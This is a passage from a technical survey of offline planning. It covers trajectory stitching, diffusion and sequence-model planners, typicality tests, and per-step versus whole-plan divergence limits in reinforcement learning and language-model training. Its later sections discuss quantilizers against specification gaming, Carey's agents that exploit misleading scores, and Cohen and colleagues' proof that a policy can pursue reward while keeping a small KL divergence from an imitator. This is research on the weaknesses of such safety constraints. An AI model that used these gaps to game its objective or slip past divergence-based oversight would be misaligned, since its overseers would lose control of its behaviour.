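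The two datasets use the same maze and robot, so comparing them shows how much having only pieces hurts performance. *ReBRAC-v2* (2026) reports results for one offline method with a simple moving point instead of the ant. In the giant maze, it succeeded 99.2% of the time with navigate data and never with stitch data. In the medium maze, it succeeded 90.2% of the time with stitch data, so it could join pieces when the distances were shorter.

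Results from October 2026 show how much the method of joining matters. In *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026) compare their planner, BGP, with earlier methods. GCIQL and HIQL learn values by backup, and HIQL also chooses intermediate goals. GAS and BGP search a graph. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Maze and data | GCIQL | HIQL | GAS | BGP |
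|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, giant, navigate | 0 | 65 | 78 | 88 |
| Ant, giant, stitch | 0 | 2 | 88 | 88 |
| Point, giant, stitch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99 |
| Ant, teleport, navigate | 35 | 42 | 39 | 90 |
| Ant, teleport, stitch | 17 | 36 | 39 | 92 |

HIQL's fall from 65% to 2% shows that value backups alone don't ensure successful joins over long distances. *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2025) introduces GAS, a method that avoids relying on long-distance estimates. GAS trains a network to map each state to a point, so that the distance between two points approximates the fewest steps between their states. It groups nearby states into nodes, links nodes that are at most 8 steps apart, and searches for the shortest route. Two places on opposite sides of a wall may be close in metres but far apart in steps, so GAS doesn't link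 them.

Node quality also mattered. Using only the 8% of states where the robot had made efficient progress raised success in the giant ant maze from 75% to 88%. Allowing links of up to 16 steps lowered it to 69%. That drop fits the idea that short joins are safer, but the longer limit also spaced the nodes further apart, so the study doesn't separate the two effects. A graph isn't always enough, since GAS scored zero in the giant point maze.

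The teleport maze exposes a different weakness. Its two teleporters each send the robot to one of three exits at random, and some exits lead to dead ends. The log includes lucky trips in which the robot came out near the goal. Every transition in those trips happened, so a planner that treats logged connections as reliable chooses the teleporter and succeeds about a third of the time. Bae and colleagues call such a route a "path mirage". BATS could make the same error because it assumes actions have fixed outcomes.

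BGP allows for this by looking at everywhere that logged trajectories went after passing a point. It penalizes a link if those outcomes tend to lie further from the goal, and removes the link if any of them makes the goal unreachable. Replacing this rule with ordinary estimates of the distance between nodes cut average success in the teleport maze from 91% to 44%. Some of BGP's lead in the table may reflect tuning, because the researchers report results for its best settings. Chance can also make a method look capable of joining pieces. With stitch data, HIQL succeeded about a third of the time when the maze had teleporters, because they sometimes dropped the robot near the goal, but it failed when the researchers removed them.

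### What a join needs

The simplest valid join is at a shared Markov state. If outcomes are random, the planner must consider every logged visit to that state, as BGP does, not just the visit that ended best.

When two pieces come close but don't meet, the plan needs a bridge that takes the system from one to the other. Suppose one logged car drives north through a junction at 15 metres per second and another drives east through the same spot at the same speed. Their positions match, but a plan can't switch from one trajectory to the other there because a car can't change direction instantly. If the state includes velocity, the two states are far apart, and the planner can look for a bridge in which the car brakes, turns and speeds up again.

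The distance used to decide which states to bridge should also depend on the direction of travel. GAS measures the same distance from s to s′ as from s′ to s. That is harmless in a corridor, but a robot can drop off a ledge in one step and may be unable to climb back up. A rule that links states based only on that distance could plan a route up the ledge.

A bridge rarely ends exactly on the logged state. The remaining gap grows or shrinks as the system replays the logged actions that follow, just as an error in a rollout's starting state would, unless the system observes its current state and corrects for the gap.

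Finding a bridge in a model doesn't show that it works in the real system. BATS checks each bridge with the same model that the search used to find it, so a bridge that depends on an error in the model passes the check. Logged transitions near the bridge are better evidence if the designer kept them out of the model's training, and a trial on the real system is better still. The trial only has to cover the bridge's few steps, because the log already records what followed from the state where the bridge ends.

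## What does a density model of whole sequences add?

Joining pieces of logged trajectories requires a rule for which pieces fit together, such as the distances that BATS and GAS use. A designer can instead train a sequence density model, which assigns a probability or density to whole trajectories or draws new ones from the same distribution. A plan then has whole-trajectory support if the model assigns it a high enough density. How much this adds to a single-step check depends on how much of the earlier trajectory the model uses to score the next step.

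### A sum of next-step terms

The chain rule of probability splits the probability of any sequence into next-step probabilities, each conditioned on everything that came before. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log p(τ) = log p(s₀) + Σₜ [log p(aₜ | sₜ, hₜ) + log p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, hₜ)]

Here hₜ is the history of all states and actions before step t. The formula holds whether or not the states are Markov. The sequence model contributes the dependence on hₜ. Without hₜ, the formula reduces to a sum of per-step scores, which anyone can compute without a sequence model.

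Suppose the logs hold equal numbers of journeys from A through M to C and from B through M to D. A model that predicts the next place from the current one alone learns that vehicles leave M for C half the time and for D half the time. A model that also uses the previous place learns that the road into M settles the road out. The two models give the four possible routes these probabilities:

| Route | Using the current place only | Using the whole route |
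|---|---|---|
| A to M to C | 25% | 50% |
| A to M to D | 25% | 0% |
| B to M to C | 25% | 0% |
| B to M to D | 25% | 50% |

In the sum, a low action term means that the operators seldom took that action in that situation, while a low state term means that the outcome is unlikely under the model. The action terms matter even though a planner chooses its own actions. In the battery example, they give the only warning. Drivers who arrive from A never head for D, so the action term is low, while the state term is only a guess based on vehicles from B.

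A model that takes only the last k transitions as input replaces hₜ with a short window. Its total is then a sum of scores for overlapping windows, and it misses whatever a window test of that length would miss.

### Predicting a trajectory token by token

Janner and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer, the Trajectory Transformer, on trajectories as if they were text. It sorts every number in a state, action or reward into one of 100 bins and treats the bin as a token. A robot with 11 state variables and 3 action variables produces 16 tokens per step, including one for the reward and one for the total reward still to come. Training maximizes the log-probability of each token given the earlier ones, and by the chain rule these log-probabilities sum to the log-probability of the whole sequence.

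The choice of bins affects what the probabilities mean. Equal-width bins were too coarse for a simulated cheetah whose logged speeds varied widely, and the score rose from 41 to 95 when each bin instead held an equal share of the data. But equal-share bins complicate a support test because sparse regions get wide bins, so a token there is as common overall as one in a crowded region. To recover the density, a designer has to divide each token's probability by the width of its bin.

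The planner uses beam search, a standard method for generating text. It keeps the 256 best partial plans, extends each one, and repeats until the plans are 15 steps long. It ranks plans by probability when the aim is to imitate the log, and by predicted reward when the aim is reward. In the reward case, the model's probabilities only limit the candidates. Each action token comes from the 20 most likely of the 100 bins, and each state token is the single most likely one. The search doesn't check a plan's total log-probability, so a plan can use a fairly unlikely action at every step. The model's context is also only five transitions, so it scores the end of a 15-step plan without reference to the beginning.

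On a simulated humanoid, the Trajectory Transformer's predictions stayed visually indistinguishable from real motion for 100 steps, whereas conventional one-step models failed after a few dozen. A version of the Transformer that could look back only one step did about as well as the full one. The longer context mattered more when Janner and colleagues hid each state variable with 50% probability. This fits the product argument, since history can't improve the state terms if the state is already Markov. They attribute much of the long-range accuracy to the architecture and the bins.

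The sequence model was also not enough by itself to find long routes. In D4RL's ant mazes, its estimates of future reward were too uninformative to guide the search, so the researchers replaced them with a value function trained by backups. The combination reached the goal 84% of the time, compared with 63% for the method that supplied the value function. The value function directed the search towards the goal, while the sequence model kept the candidate plans close to the logged data.

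### Denoising a whole plan at once

Diffusion models, best known for generating images, start from random noise and remove it gradually. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to trajectories in a planner called Diffuser. Diffuser represents a plan as a grid with one column per step, each holding a state and an action. Its network learns to predict the noise that has been added to logged trajectories. To plan, Diffuser fills the grid with pure noise, then removes a little from all the steps at once in each round. After every round, it overwrites the first column's state with the current state and, if there is a goal, the last column's state with the goal. This overwriting is called inpainting, after the technique for filling gaps in pictures.

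Planning then amounts to sampling from a modified distribution:

p̃(τ) ∝ p(τ) × h(τ)

The density p is learned from the logged data, and h measures how well a plan meets the task. The same trained model can serve many tasks because only h changes. But the product of p and h sets no minimum for p, so a strong enough preference for reward can outweigh a low density.

On D4RL's two-dimensional mazes, where a reference expert scores 100, Diffuser scored between 114 and 123. A planner that searched over action sequences using the true dynamics scored between 5 and 33, so accurate prediction wasn't enough to find a long route. On walking and running tasks, Diffuser did no better than random when used as an ordinary dynamics model inside that kind of search, so its strength lay in generating plans from the learned distribution.

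Diffuser can also join pieces of different training trajectories. After training only on straight-line trajectories, it produced V-shaped plans that switched from one line to another where the lines crossed. Later planners have mostly kept the denoising but changed how they combine pieces, partly because of what researchers learned about why Diffuser could join them.

### Local and global information

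Diffuser can produce the V because its convolutional network has a small receptive field, which means that in one round it adjusts each step using only the steps near it. Every short stretch before the corner resembles one logged line, and every short stretch after it resembles another. The network has no information about the rest of the plan that would count against the change of line. The few steps around the corner match no logged line, so the model also has to generalise a little. Over many rounds, information spreads from neighbour to neighbour, which is how a goal fixed at the end can influence the beginning.

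Conditioning every step directly on the start and the goal has the opposite effect, because the network can then learn which logged trajectory belongs to each start and goal, and reproduce it. A new pair has no matching trajectory to reproduce.

O'Mahoney, Yu and Havoutis (2025) tested this in *Improving Trajectory Stitching with Flow Models* on a simulated Franka Panda robot arm, using flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. The training motions formed a cross and always ran from one tip to the opposite tip. The test plans had to connect pairs of tips that no training motion had connected. The researchers measured a "stitching error", the mean squared difference between the ends of the generated plan and the required start and goal.

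| Network | Start and goal inpainted | Start and goal as direct input |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional (local receptive field) | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Transformer (global receptive field) | 0.30 | 1.73 |

Supplying the start and goal directly multiplied the error by 4.4 for the convolutional network and by 5.8 for the transformer. Switching from the convolutional network to the transformer only about doubled the error, so the form of conditioning mattered more than the architecture. Restricting the transformer's attention to adjacent steps didn't work in practice, so locality isn't sufficient. The test measured gaps at the ends of plans, so it doesn't show how often the arm would have completed the motion.

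The results depended as much on the data as on the network. The best result required adding random noise to the recorded actions, drawn separately for each joint. The error rose to 0.81 without noise and to 1.62 when every joint received the same noise value. O'Mahoney and colleagues suggest that independent noise breaks up fixed patterns among the joints that otherwise link each segment to its own continuation.

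They then placed a sphere in the arm's path, although its training motions were almost straight. Their planner avoided obstacles up to four times as large as those the baselines could avoid. An older diffusion planner could barely get around a 3 cm sphere. Stronger guidance away from the obstacle made plans violate the arm's dynamics more, which is the risk of letting h outweigh p.

### Composing long plans from short ones

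A model can have locality built into its definition of density. Luo, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition*, divide a plan into K overlapping chunks τ₁ to τ_K and model its density as

p(τ | start, goal) ∝ p(τ₁ | start, τ₂) × p(τ₂ | τ₁, τ₃) × … × p(τ_K | τ_K₋₁, goal)

In the planner CompDiffuser, each chunk of a trajectory depends only on its neighbours, and in practice only on the parts where they overlap. The planner therefore needs training data no longer than a chunk. It starts every chunk as noise and denoises them all in step, using each chunk's partly denoised neighbours as input, so that adjacent chunks fit together.

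The first tests of CompDiffuser used the point-maze datasets of Ghugare and colleagues, in which each logged trajectory stays within one region. CompDiffuser solved every test in all three mazes, while Decision Diffuser, which generates the long trajectory as a single piece, solved 0%, 30% and 0%. A model of the whole sequence did badly here because its data contained none of the required sequences.

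Lee and Choi (2025), in *State-Covering Trajectory Stitching for Diffusion Planners*, change the data instead of the planner. Their method, SCoTS, builds long artificial trajectories before training:

1. It learns a map of states based on step counts, as GAS does.
2. It takes a logged segment, finds others that begin near its end on this map, and picks one that makes progress in a randomly chosen direction and reaches somewhere new.
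3. A diffusion model redraws the added segment so that it starts exactly where the previous one ended.
4. After many repetitions, another network fills in the actions.

An ordinary diffusion planner then trains on the result. The table compares success rates, in percent, on OGBench mazes. The logged "stitch" trajectories cover at most four maze cells, while a test route can cover 30. The "explore" trajectories change direction at random every ten steps. Generative Skill Chaining (GSC) is an earlier method that composes short segments at planning time. Hierarchical Diffuser is the planner that SCoTS trains, but in the table it is trained without the artificial data.

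| Maze and data | Hierarchical Diffuser | GSC | CompDiffuser | SCoTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, giant, stitch | 0 | 29 | 68 | 100 |
| Ant, medium, stitch | 71 | 97 | 96 | 97 |
| Ant, large, stitch | 36 | 66 | 86 | 93 |
| Ant, giant, stitch | 0 | 20 | 65 | 87 |
| Ant, large, explore | 13 | 21 | 27 | 98 |

The comparison between SCoTS and Hierarchical Diffuser is the most informative, because both use the same planner and the difference in results comes from the artificial trajectories. SCoTS's lead over CompDiffuser may come partly from a different low-level controller. In the two giant mazes, SCoTS does about as well as BGP did with an explicit graph. Baseline results also vary between papers. For the giant ant maze, Luo and colleagues report 21% for HIQL and Lee and Choi report 2%, probably because the 21% comes from a rerun that allowed more steps per attempt.

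Much of CompDiffuser's success depended on correcting plans during execution. When it had to follow one plan to the end, its success rate in the giant ant maze fell from 65% to 27%, while SCoTS's fell only from 87% to 84%. Luo and colleagues warn that errors can build up as information passes through a long chain of chunks. CompDiffuser avoids the usual compounding error of a rollout, but distant parts of its plan can still be inconsistent with each other.

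### Segments that fit locally and clash globally

Suppose a long wall runs between the start and the goal, with a corridor on each side. Logged segments follow both corridors, so a segment on either side is plausible. If nine segments each chose a side independently and with equal probability, all nine would agree about once in 256 attempts. Composed planners do better because they pass information between neighbouring segments, but segments far apart influence each other only through those in between.

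When neighbouring segments disagree, many methods average them where they overlap. If one segment passes 1 metre to the left of the wall's centre and the next passes 1 metre to the right, their average runs through the wall. *Compositional Diffusion with Guided Search for Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) calls this mode-averaging, where a mode is one of several separate clusters of likely trajectories. To avoid it, the paper's method repeats the denoising so that information travels further, generates several candidate plans, and discards those whose segments have low likelihood. A segment through a wall should have low likelihood because no logged segment resembles it.

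Two other papers trace the problem to different parts of the method. *Energy-based Compositional Diffusion Planning* (2026) argues that averaging or overwriting the overlaps can't ensure a consistent plan, because it isn't a mathematically correct way to combine the segments' densities. The paper describes existing planners as either fast and inconsistent or consistent and very slow. *Marginal-Preserving Coupled Diffusion Composition for Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) attributes the problem to the starting noise, which planners usually draw separately for each segment. This can send neighbouring segments towards different corridors before any information passes between them. Coupling the noise improved results on OGBench's long tasks with almost no extra computation and no retraining.

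In *Refining Compositional Diffusion for Reliable Long-Horizon Planning*, Lee, Luo and colleagues (2026) steer the whole composed plan towards high density. They estimate density from how well the diffusion model can reconstruct the plan, and add a penalty when segments don't match where they overlap. The gains were largest on long tasks, where averaging harms plans most. All four approaches can make segments agree only about what the model represents, which includes the side of the wall but not an unrecorded battery charge.

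### A hundred heads

Steering towards high density, or rejecting plans with low density, assumes that a more probable sequence is a more normal one. For long sequences this can be badly wrong. Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times, and it lands heads 60% of the time. All heads has probability 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 2⁻⁷⁴. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails has probability 0.6⁶⁰ × 0.4⁴⁰, or about 2⁻⁹⁷. All heads is therefore about 11 million times as likely as any one of those sequences. But it will almost certainly never occur, and the coin will normally produce about 60 heads, because only one sequence is all heads while about 1.4 × 10²⁸ have exactly 60.

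A minimum-likelihood test accepts every sequence whose probability is above some cut-off. Any cut-off low enough to accept ordinary sequences also accepts all heads.

A typicality test adds an upper limit on the sequence's probability. It compares −log₂ p for the sequence with its average for real data, which is the entropy of the source. For this coin the average is 97.1 bits and the standard deviation is 2.9 bits. A test that allows three standard deviations either way accepts sequences with 46 to 74 heads, which covers about 99.7% of real ones. All heads comes to 73.7 bits, eight standard deviations below the average, so the test rejects it.

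Whether that rejection is right depends on what the heads stand for. Suppose they stand for outcomes, such as those of 100 grasps that each have a 60% chance of holding. A model that always predicts the most likely outcome will predict 100 successful grasps in a row, although about 40 would fail. The Trajectory Transformer's search builds plans this way, since it takes the most likely value for every state token. A typicality test on the state terms would flag such a plan.

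Now suppose each flip is an action and heads is the right choice, which an operator makes 60% of the time. The best plan is all heads, but a typicality test rejects it because it makes the right choice more often than the operator did in the log. Janner and colleagues found that highly probable action sequences can be good ones. When they trained a model on expert data and searched for the most probable trajectories, the resulting controller scored 104% and 109% on two walking and hopping tasks, where 100% is expert performance. The upper limit on likelihood should therefore apply only to the state terms, which an autoregressive model computes separately from the action terms. Diffuser generates states and actions jointly, and its training maximizes only a bound on the likelihood of the whole plan, so it doesn't directly provide separate totals for states and actions.

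Typicality tests have other limits:

- **Deviations can cancel.** Sixty heads followed by forty tails has exactly the typical probability and passes. The heads are 14 bits too likely and the tails are 14 bits too unlikely. Testing each part separately would catch both.
- **Short plans contain too little evidence.** With this coin, a three-standard-deviation test can't reject all heads until there are at least 14 tosses.
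- **Pooled logs widen the range.** If several operators produced the log, each may have a different typical total, and a range wide enough for all of them can accept plans that are typical of none.
- **Density depends on the units.** With continuous states, recording the square of a speed instead of the speed changes which trajectories have the highest density.

### Which joins get density?

A neural network trained on the journeys through M will usually give routes probabilities between those in the two columns. Suppose it gives a vehicle from A a 5% chance of heading for D and then predicts a safe arrival. The route from A through M to D gets a probability of 2.5%. A cut-off of 1% accepts this new route and a cut-off of 5% rejects it, whether or not the vehicle has enough charge to arrive. If the log records only places, no cut-off can distinguish a vehicle with enough charge from one without.

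The methods that improve stitching make the model accept more joins. Adding noise to the recorded actions helped the Franka arm combine motions, but it also taught the model to produce jerky ones, so O'Mahoney and colleagues had to smooth the plans before running them on the real arm. They found a direct trade-off between smooth motion at low noise and reliable stitching at high noise.

SCoTS also changes what the density means. The planner trains on trajectories that were never executed, so a high density means that a plan resembles logged segments and the joins the algorithm made between them. If a bad join enters this artificial data, the density model will treat it as normal. Lee and Choi compared their joins with the true simulator and found that the diffusion step greatly reduced violations of the dynamics. But their distance, like the one in GAS, ignores direction, which they acknowledge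 could be a problem where actions are irreversible.

CompDiffuser's overlaps can rule out a bad join if they include the right variables. If the state includes battery charge, the chunk from A and the logged chunk to D don't match at M. But adding variables makes the density harder to learn. In the giant ant maze, CompDiffuser succeeded 65% of the time when it planned only the ant's position, 41% when it also planned the joint positions, and 28% when it added the joint velocities. Leaving out the joints did no harm because a separate controller handled them during execution. Planning only position would also leave out battery charge, and no controller could make up for a lack of charge halfway to D.

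## How far can an optimizer move a plan while obeying a limit at each step?

A designer can let the optimizer search for a higher score while requiring its action at each step to stay close to what the behaviour policy would do. This is an alternative to scoring whole plans with a density model. A small limit at each step can still permit a large change to the whole plan.

### Limits that add and limits that multiply

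The usual measure of closeness is the KL divergence. In a state s, the divergence of a new policy π from the behaviour policy π_β is

KL(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) × log [π(a|s) / π_β(a|s)]

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For whole trajectories, the definition uses p(τ) in place of the action probabilities. If both policies act in the same environment, the starting-state and transition factors cancel, as they do in the per-trajectory concentrability coefficient. The logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum:

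log [p(τ) under π / p(τ) under π_β] = Σₜ log [π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_β(aₜ|sₜ)]

Averaging this over the trajectories that π produces gives the trajectory KL. The trajectory KL is therefore the sum over steps of the average KL(sₜ) in the states π reaches. If KL(s) is at most d in every state, the total over T steps is at most Td. Kim and Sreenath use this identity to train a policy by subtracting λ times the trajectory KL from the total reward, which amounts to subtracting λ times the log ratio at each step.

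If the behaviour policy produces an outcome with probability p, any policy that makes that outcome certain has a trajectory KL of at least log(1/p). A limit of 0.1 nats per step allows 5 nats over 50 steps, which is enough to make a 1-in-148 outcome certain. Over 200 steps it allows 20 nats, which is enough for a 1-in-485-million outcome. If the behaviour policy goes left 90% of the time, a policy that always goes left has a KL of 0.105 nats per step, or 5.3 nats over 50 steps.

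Some designers cap the probability ratio, and these caps multiply across steps. If no action may become more than 1.2 times as likely as before, a 20-step plan can become about 38 times as likely (1.2²⁰), and a 50-step plan about 9,100 times as likely.

The sum Td assumes that the limit holds in every state. A limit on the average is weaker, because a policy can depart completely from the behaviour policy in a state it rarely reaches. If it reaches that state once in 1,000 trajectories and diverges by 1 nat there, the average total is only 0.001 nats. The transition terms also no longer cancel when a designer compares plans imagined in a learned model with trajectories from the real system. Each step then adds a term for the difference between the model's transitions and the real ones, which no limit on the policy controls.

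### One draw from the best plans

A quantilizer limits the ratio for a whole plan directly. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it for agents whose objective leaves out something their operators care about. The agent starts from a trusted distribution over plans, such as those a human operator would make. It ranks the plans by expected score and draws one at random from the top fraction q.

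The draw makes each plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was before. For any cost that is never negative, it follows that

average cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × average cost under the trusted distribution

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's results, gives the factor as 10 for the top 10% and 100 for the top 1%. If an operator's plans wreck a vehicle once in 100,000 trips, plans drawn from the operator's top 1% wreck one at most once in 1,000. The guarantee doesn't require the designer to know what the harm is, which makes it attractive when a planner's model has unknown errors. Carey's *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019) notes that Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch independently arrived at the same idea for planning in a learned model.

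Taylor proved that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with this kind of cost guarantee. But the guarantee holds only if the trusted distribution's hidden costs are low on average and there is a limit on how much hidden good a plan can do. Carey proved that if the hidden part of a plan's value can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation keeps any guarantee. For example, a slow plan might score badly but avoid a hazard that the score leaves out, and a quantilizer would discard it.

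The guarantee also depends on making the selection once, over whole plans. An agent that draws from the best fraction q of actions at every step can multiply a plan's probability by 1/q per step, or (1/q)ᵀ over T steps. Suppose an operator takes each of 20 shortcuts 10% of the time, independently, and that one shortcut does no harm but all 20 together drain the battery. An agent that draws from the top 10% of actions at each step, and ranks every shortcut highest, takes all 20 on every trip, while the operator would do so once in 10²⁰ trips. To limit the overall factor to 10, the agent would have to draw from the best 89% of actions at each step, which hardly improves on the operator.

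Damage that adds up across steps is less of a problem. If each shortcut did separate damage and no choice affected later states, drawing from the top 10% at every step would raise the average damage at most tenfold. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* builds on a similar assumption. It treats the unknown damage as a penalty within the reward and chooses a whole policy at once. The resulting policy depends only on the current state, and a computer can find it in polynomial time, so selecting over whole policies need not be much harder than ordinary optimization.

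A contributor to the online discussion *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* observes that chaining 100 actions, each at the 99th percentile, is different from picking a policy at the 99th percentile, and that the results of the chained actions soon leave the familiar distribution. The contributor is not sure this is always bad, since a plan to cure cancer has to do something new.

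Repeated rounds of search compound in the same way as repeated steps. The cross-entropy planner described earlier refits its sampling distribution 30 times, each time to the best tenth of its action sequences. If each refit matched the selected tenth exactly, the planner would end up sampling from the top 10⁻³⁰ of its original distribution. By contrast, drawing 300 plans from a trusted distribution once and keeping the best makes no plan more than 300 times as likely as it was under that distribution.

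Carey tested quantilizers on three games, giving each agent a misleading score. In Hopper, the score rewarded the simulated robot for leaning forward, while the true aim was to keep hopping forward. The quantilizers learned by imitating the top-scoring fraction of human demonstrations. They beat the agents that simply maximized the score in all three games. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer trained on the top 1% did substantially better in Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games, including Video Pinball, the only game that met the conditions of the guarantee. Even there, the guarantee did not strictly apply, because Carey's quantilizers had only a sample of demonstrations and could only approximate the selected distribution.

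### Budgets for thousands of tokens

Language-model training is a severe test of per-step limits, because each token is an action and a response can contain thousands. One version of the model, the rollout policy, writes a batch of responses. The training software then updates another version, using the old responses to estimate how the new version would score. The estimate gets worse as the two versions become less alike. They differ even before the first update, because the programs for generating text and for training the model round their calculations differently.

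Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method, clips the probability ratio of each token separately. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) study what a limit on every token implies for the error in the estimate when the reward for a response is between 0 and 1. The table uses their example, in which no token's KL divergence exceeds 0.0001 nats, and its last column follows from their formulas.

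| How the bound grows with length T | Bound at 4,096 tokens | Length at which it reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| T² | 1,677 | about 100 tokens |
| T^1.5 | 35.0 | about 380 tokens |
| T | 8.2 | about 500 tokens |

The error at a token depends on how much the two versions differ there and on how much the preceding text has shifted. In the classical bound, the shift grows in proportion to the number of earlier tokens, and summing over the response gives T². The second bound uses the additivity of KL, so the total after t tokens is at most t times the per-token limit. By Pinsker's inequality, the shift in probabilities grows at most with the square root of that total, and summing gives T^1.5. The third bound applies the total KL of the whole response at every token, so the sum grows only as T. It looks best here partly because the example sets that total to 0.01 nats, far below the 0.41 that the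 per-token limit would permit.

A variant that measures differences in probability directly lowers the last bound to 4.1, which is 409 times smaller than the classical bound. Even this bound is very loose for a response of 4,096 tokens, because average reward can't change by more than 1.

Trust Region Masking enforces its limit by discarding whole responses. TRM-Max excludes a response from training if the KL at any token exceeds a threshold, while TRM-Avg applies a threshold to the average KL. Dropping only the high-KL tokens would leave the two versions of the model just as far apart, and the rest of the response would still follow from text that the new version might not have written.

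The bound assumes that the limit holds in every context the model can reach, in which case nothing is rejected. If any response is rejected, the bound no longer applies, so rejection alone doesn't guarantee it. Li and colleagues recommend using the acceptance rate to test the assumption. Longer responses are more likely to be rejected because each extra token is another chance to exceed the threshold.

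In the experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model learned to solve mathematics problems. Training stayed stable with either TRM-Max at a threshold of 0.05 or TRM-Avg at a threshold of 0.001. Doubling either threshold made training fail, but using the two doubled thresholds together worked. The maximum catches a sudden jump at one token, and the average catches slow drift. All of these thresholds are far looser than the 0.0001 in the worked example, so the stability is an experimental finding that the theory doesn't explain.

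An average over the whole response has a weakness of its own, because a large early departure can pass if the later tokens are quiet. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with a running budget in a method called CPPO. An early change affects every token after it, so in their error bound the weight on a token's divergence is proportional to the number of tokens still to come. With Dₜ for the divergence at token t, measured as a difference in probabilities, the rule is

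wₜDₜ ≤ the smaller of δ and (δ + δ_b × Wₜ₋₁ − Sₜ₋₁)

Here δ is the limit for a single token, δ_b is the average allowed over the text so far, Sₜ₋₁ is the weighted divergence already used and Wₜ₋₁ is the sum of the weights. The weights wₜ fall from 1 at the first token to 0.8 at the last, which makes the limit 25% looser at the end. Mao and colleagues used δ = 0.15 and δ_b = 0.015 for one model. With these values, and with the early weights treated as 1, the eleventh token's allowance falls from 0.15 to 0.10 if each of the first ten tokens diverges by 0.02. When a token exceeds its allowance, the method drops any update that would push the token's probability further from the old value.

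They compared CPPO with other limits on four models. The scores are average percentages on three years of the AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. In this comparison, GRPO clips token ratios, as PPO does, and DPPO applies the same divergence limit to every token.

| Method | Scope of the limit | 1.7B | 1.7B base | 8B base | 30B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | each token's ratio | 27.9 | 8.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
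| DPPO | each token's divergence | 28.2 | 10.9 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
| TRM-Max | whole response, by its worst token | 25.2 | 9.7 | 26.7 | 20.3 |
| TRM-Avg | whole response, by its average | 26.9 | 11.7 | 28.0 | 49.0 |
| CPPO | each token and the text so far | 31.9 | 12.8 | 31.1 | 54.8 |

The comparison with DPPO is the most controlled, because both methods use the same divergence measure and δ. The scores for Trust Region Masking come from runs by its competitors, who used thresholds from the original paper. Each method's score is the best it reached during training. Two further tests support the running budget. Randomly shuffling the position-dependent limits lowered the scores. Rejecting whole responses with the same thresholds did no better than DPPO, so the timing of the limit mattered as well as its size.

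The theoretical gain is modest. With these settings, the budget shrinks the classical bound to about an eighth of its original size, but the bound still grows as T². The experiments measure accuracy in mathematics, where a program can check the answer. They don't show that a model with a running budget avoids behaviour its designers would object to.

### When the reference is a guess

Adding up divergence over the whole plan accounts for small deviations that accumulate across steps, but the total still measures distance from a reference policy. A designer rarely has the trusted operator's actual policy, so the reference is usually an imitator trained on the operator's records. In situations those records don't cover, the imitator has to extrapolate, and a plan can stay close to its predictions while doing something the operator would never do.

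A policy can have a low KL divergence from an imitator but a high one from the operator being imitated, even when the imitation is excellent. Suppose an operator never drives onto a closed bridge, and an imitator does so with probability 0.5% but otherwise matches the operator. The operator's KL from the imitator is only 0.005 nats. A new policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL from it, but infinite KL from the operator. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) use an example of this form in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, then prove a more troubling result about long sequences.

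Their imitator is an idealized Bayesian one. It considers every computable hypothesis about how the demonstrator acts, starts by giving a hypothesis with a program n bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, and updates the weights on the record. The theorem concerns the moment when some event E happens for the first time. For any achievable level of expected reward below the maximum, there is a policy that exceeds it, and whose KL from the imitator over the entire remaining sequence is at most about

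Δ = K(reward function) + K(E) + K(target) + constant

bits, where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that computes x. The target term describes the desired reward level multiplied by the imitator's probability for the history so far. The proof runs as follows:

1. Take any hypothesis about the demonstrator. Write a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens and afterwards predicts that the demonstrator will pursue the reward.
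2. The twin needs at most Δ extra bits of program to recognise E and search for a policy that reaches the target. Its starting weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times that of the original.
3. Until E happens, the two make identical predictions, so no amount of data can lower the twin's weight relative to the original.
4. When E happens, the twins together hold at least about 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight. The imitator therefore gives every action sequence at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it, and the KL can't exceed Δ bits.

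This argument does not depend on how the demonstrator really behaves after E or on how long the future is. If Δ is 20 bits, or about 14 nats, the policy can pursue the reward for 10,000 steps using an average of 0.0014 nats per step. It uses most of the 14 nats at the switch, when it first takes an action to which the imitator assigns low probability. A strict limit on each step would therefore hinder the switch more than a limit on the total does, because the policy can use up the total all at once.

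More training data helps very little. Some events that had never happened will appear in the new data, but the complexity of the simplest one still missing grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem matters for safety only if a near-maximal reward means bad behaviour, as it can when the reward leaves out something important. It also shows only that a policy with near-maximal reward exists, and no real system can run the idealized imitator. Changing the measure of distance doesn't help. A limit on total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes, lets an optimizer take an action that the reference never takes. A limit on KL rules out such an action if the reference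 gives it a probability of exactly zero.

### A teacher who stops talking

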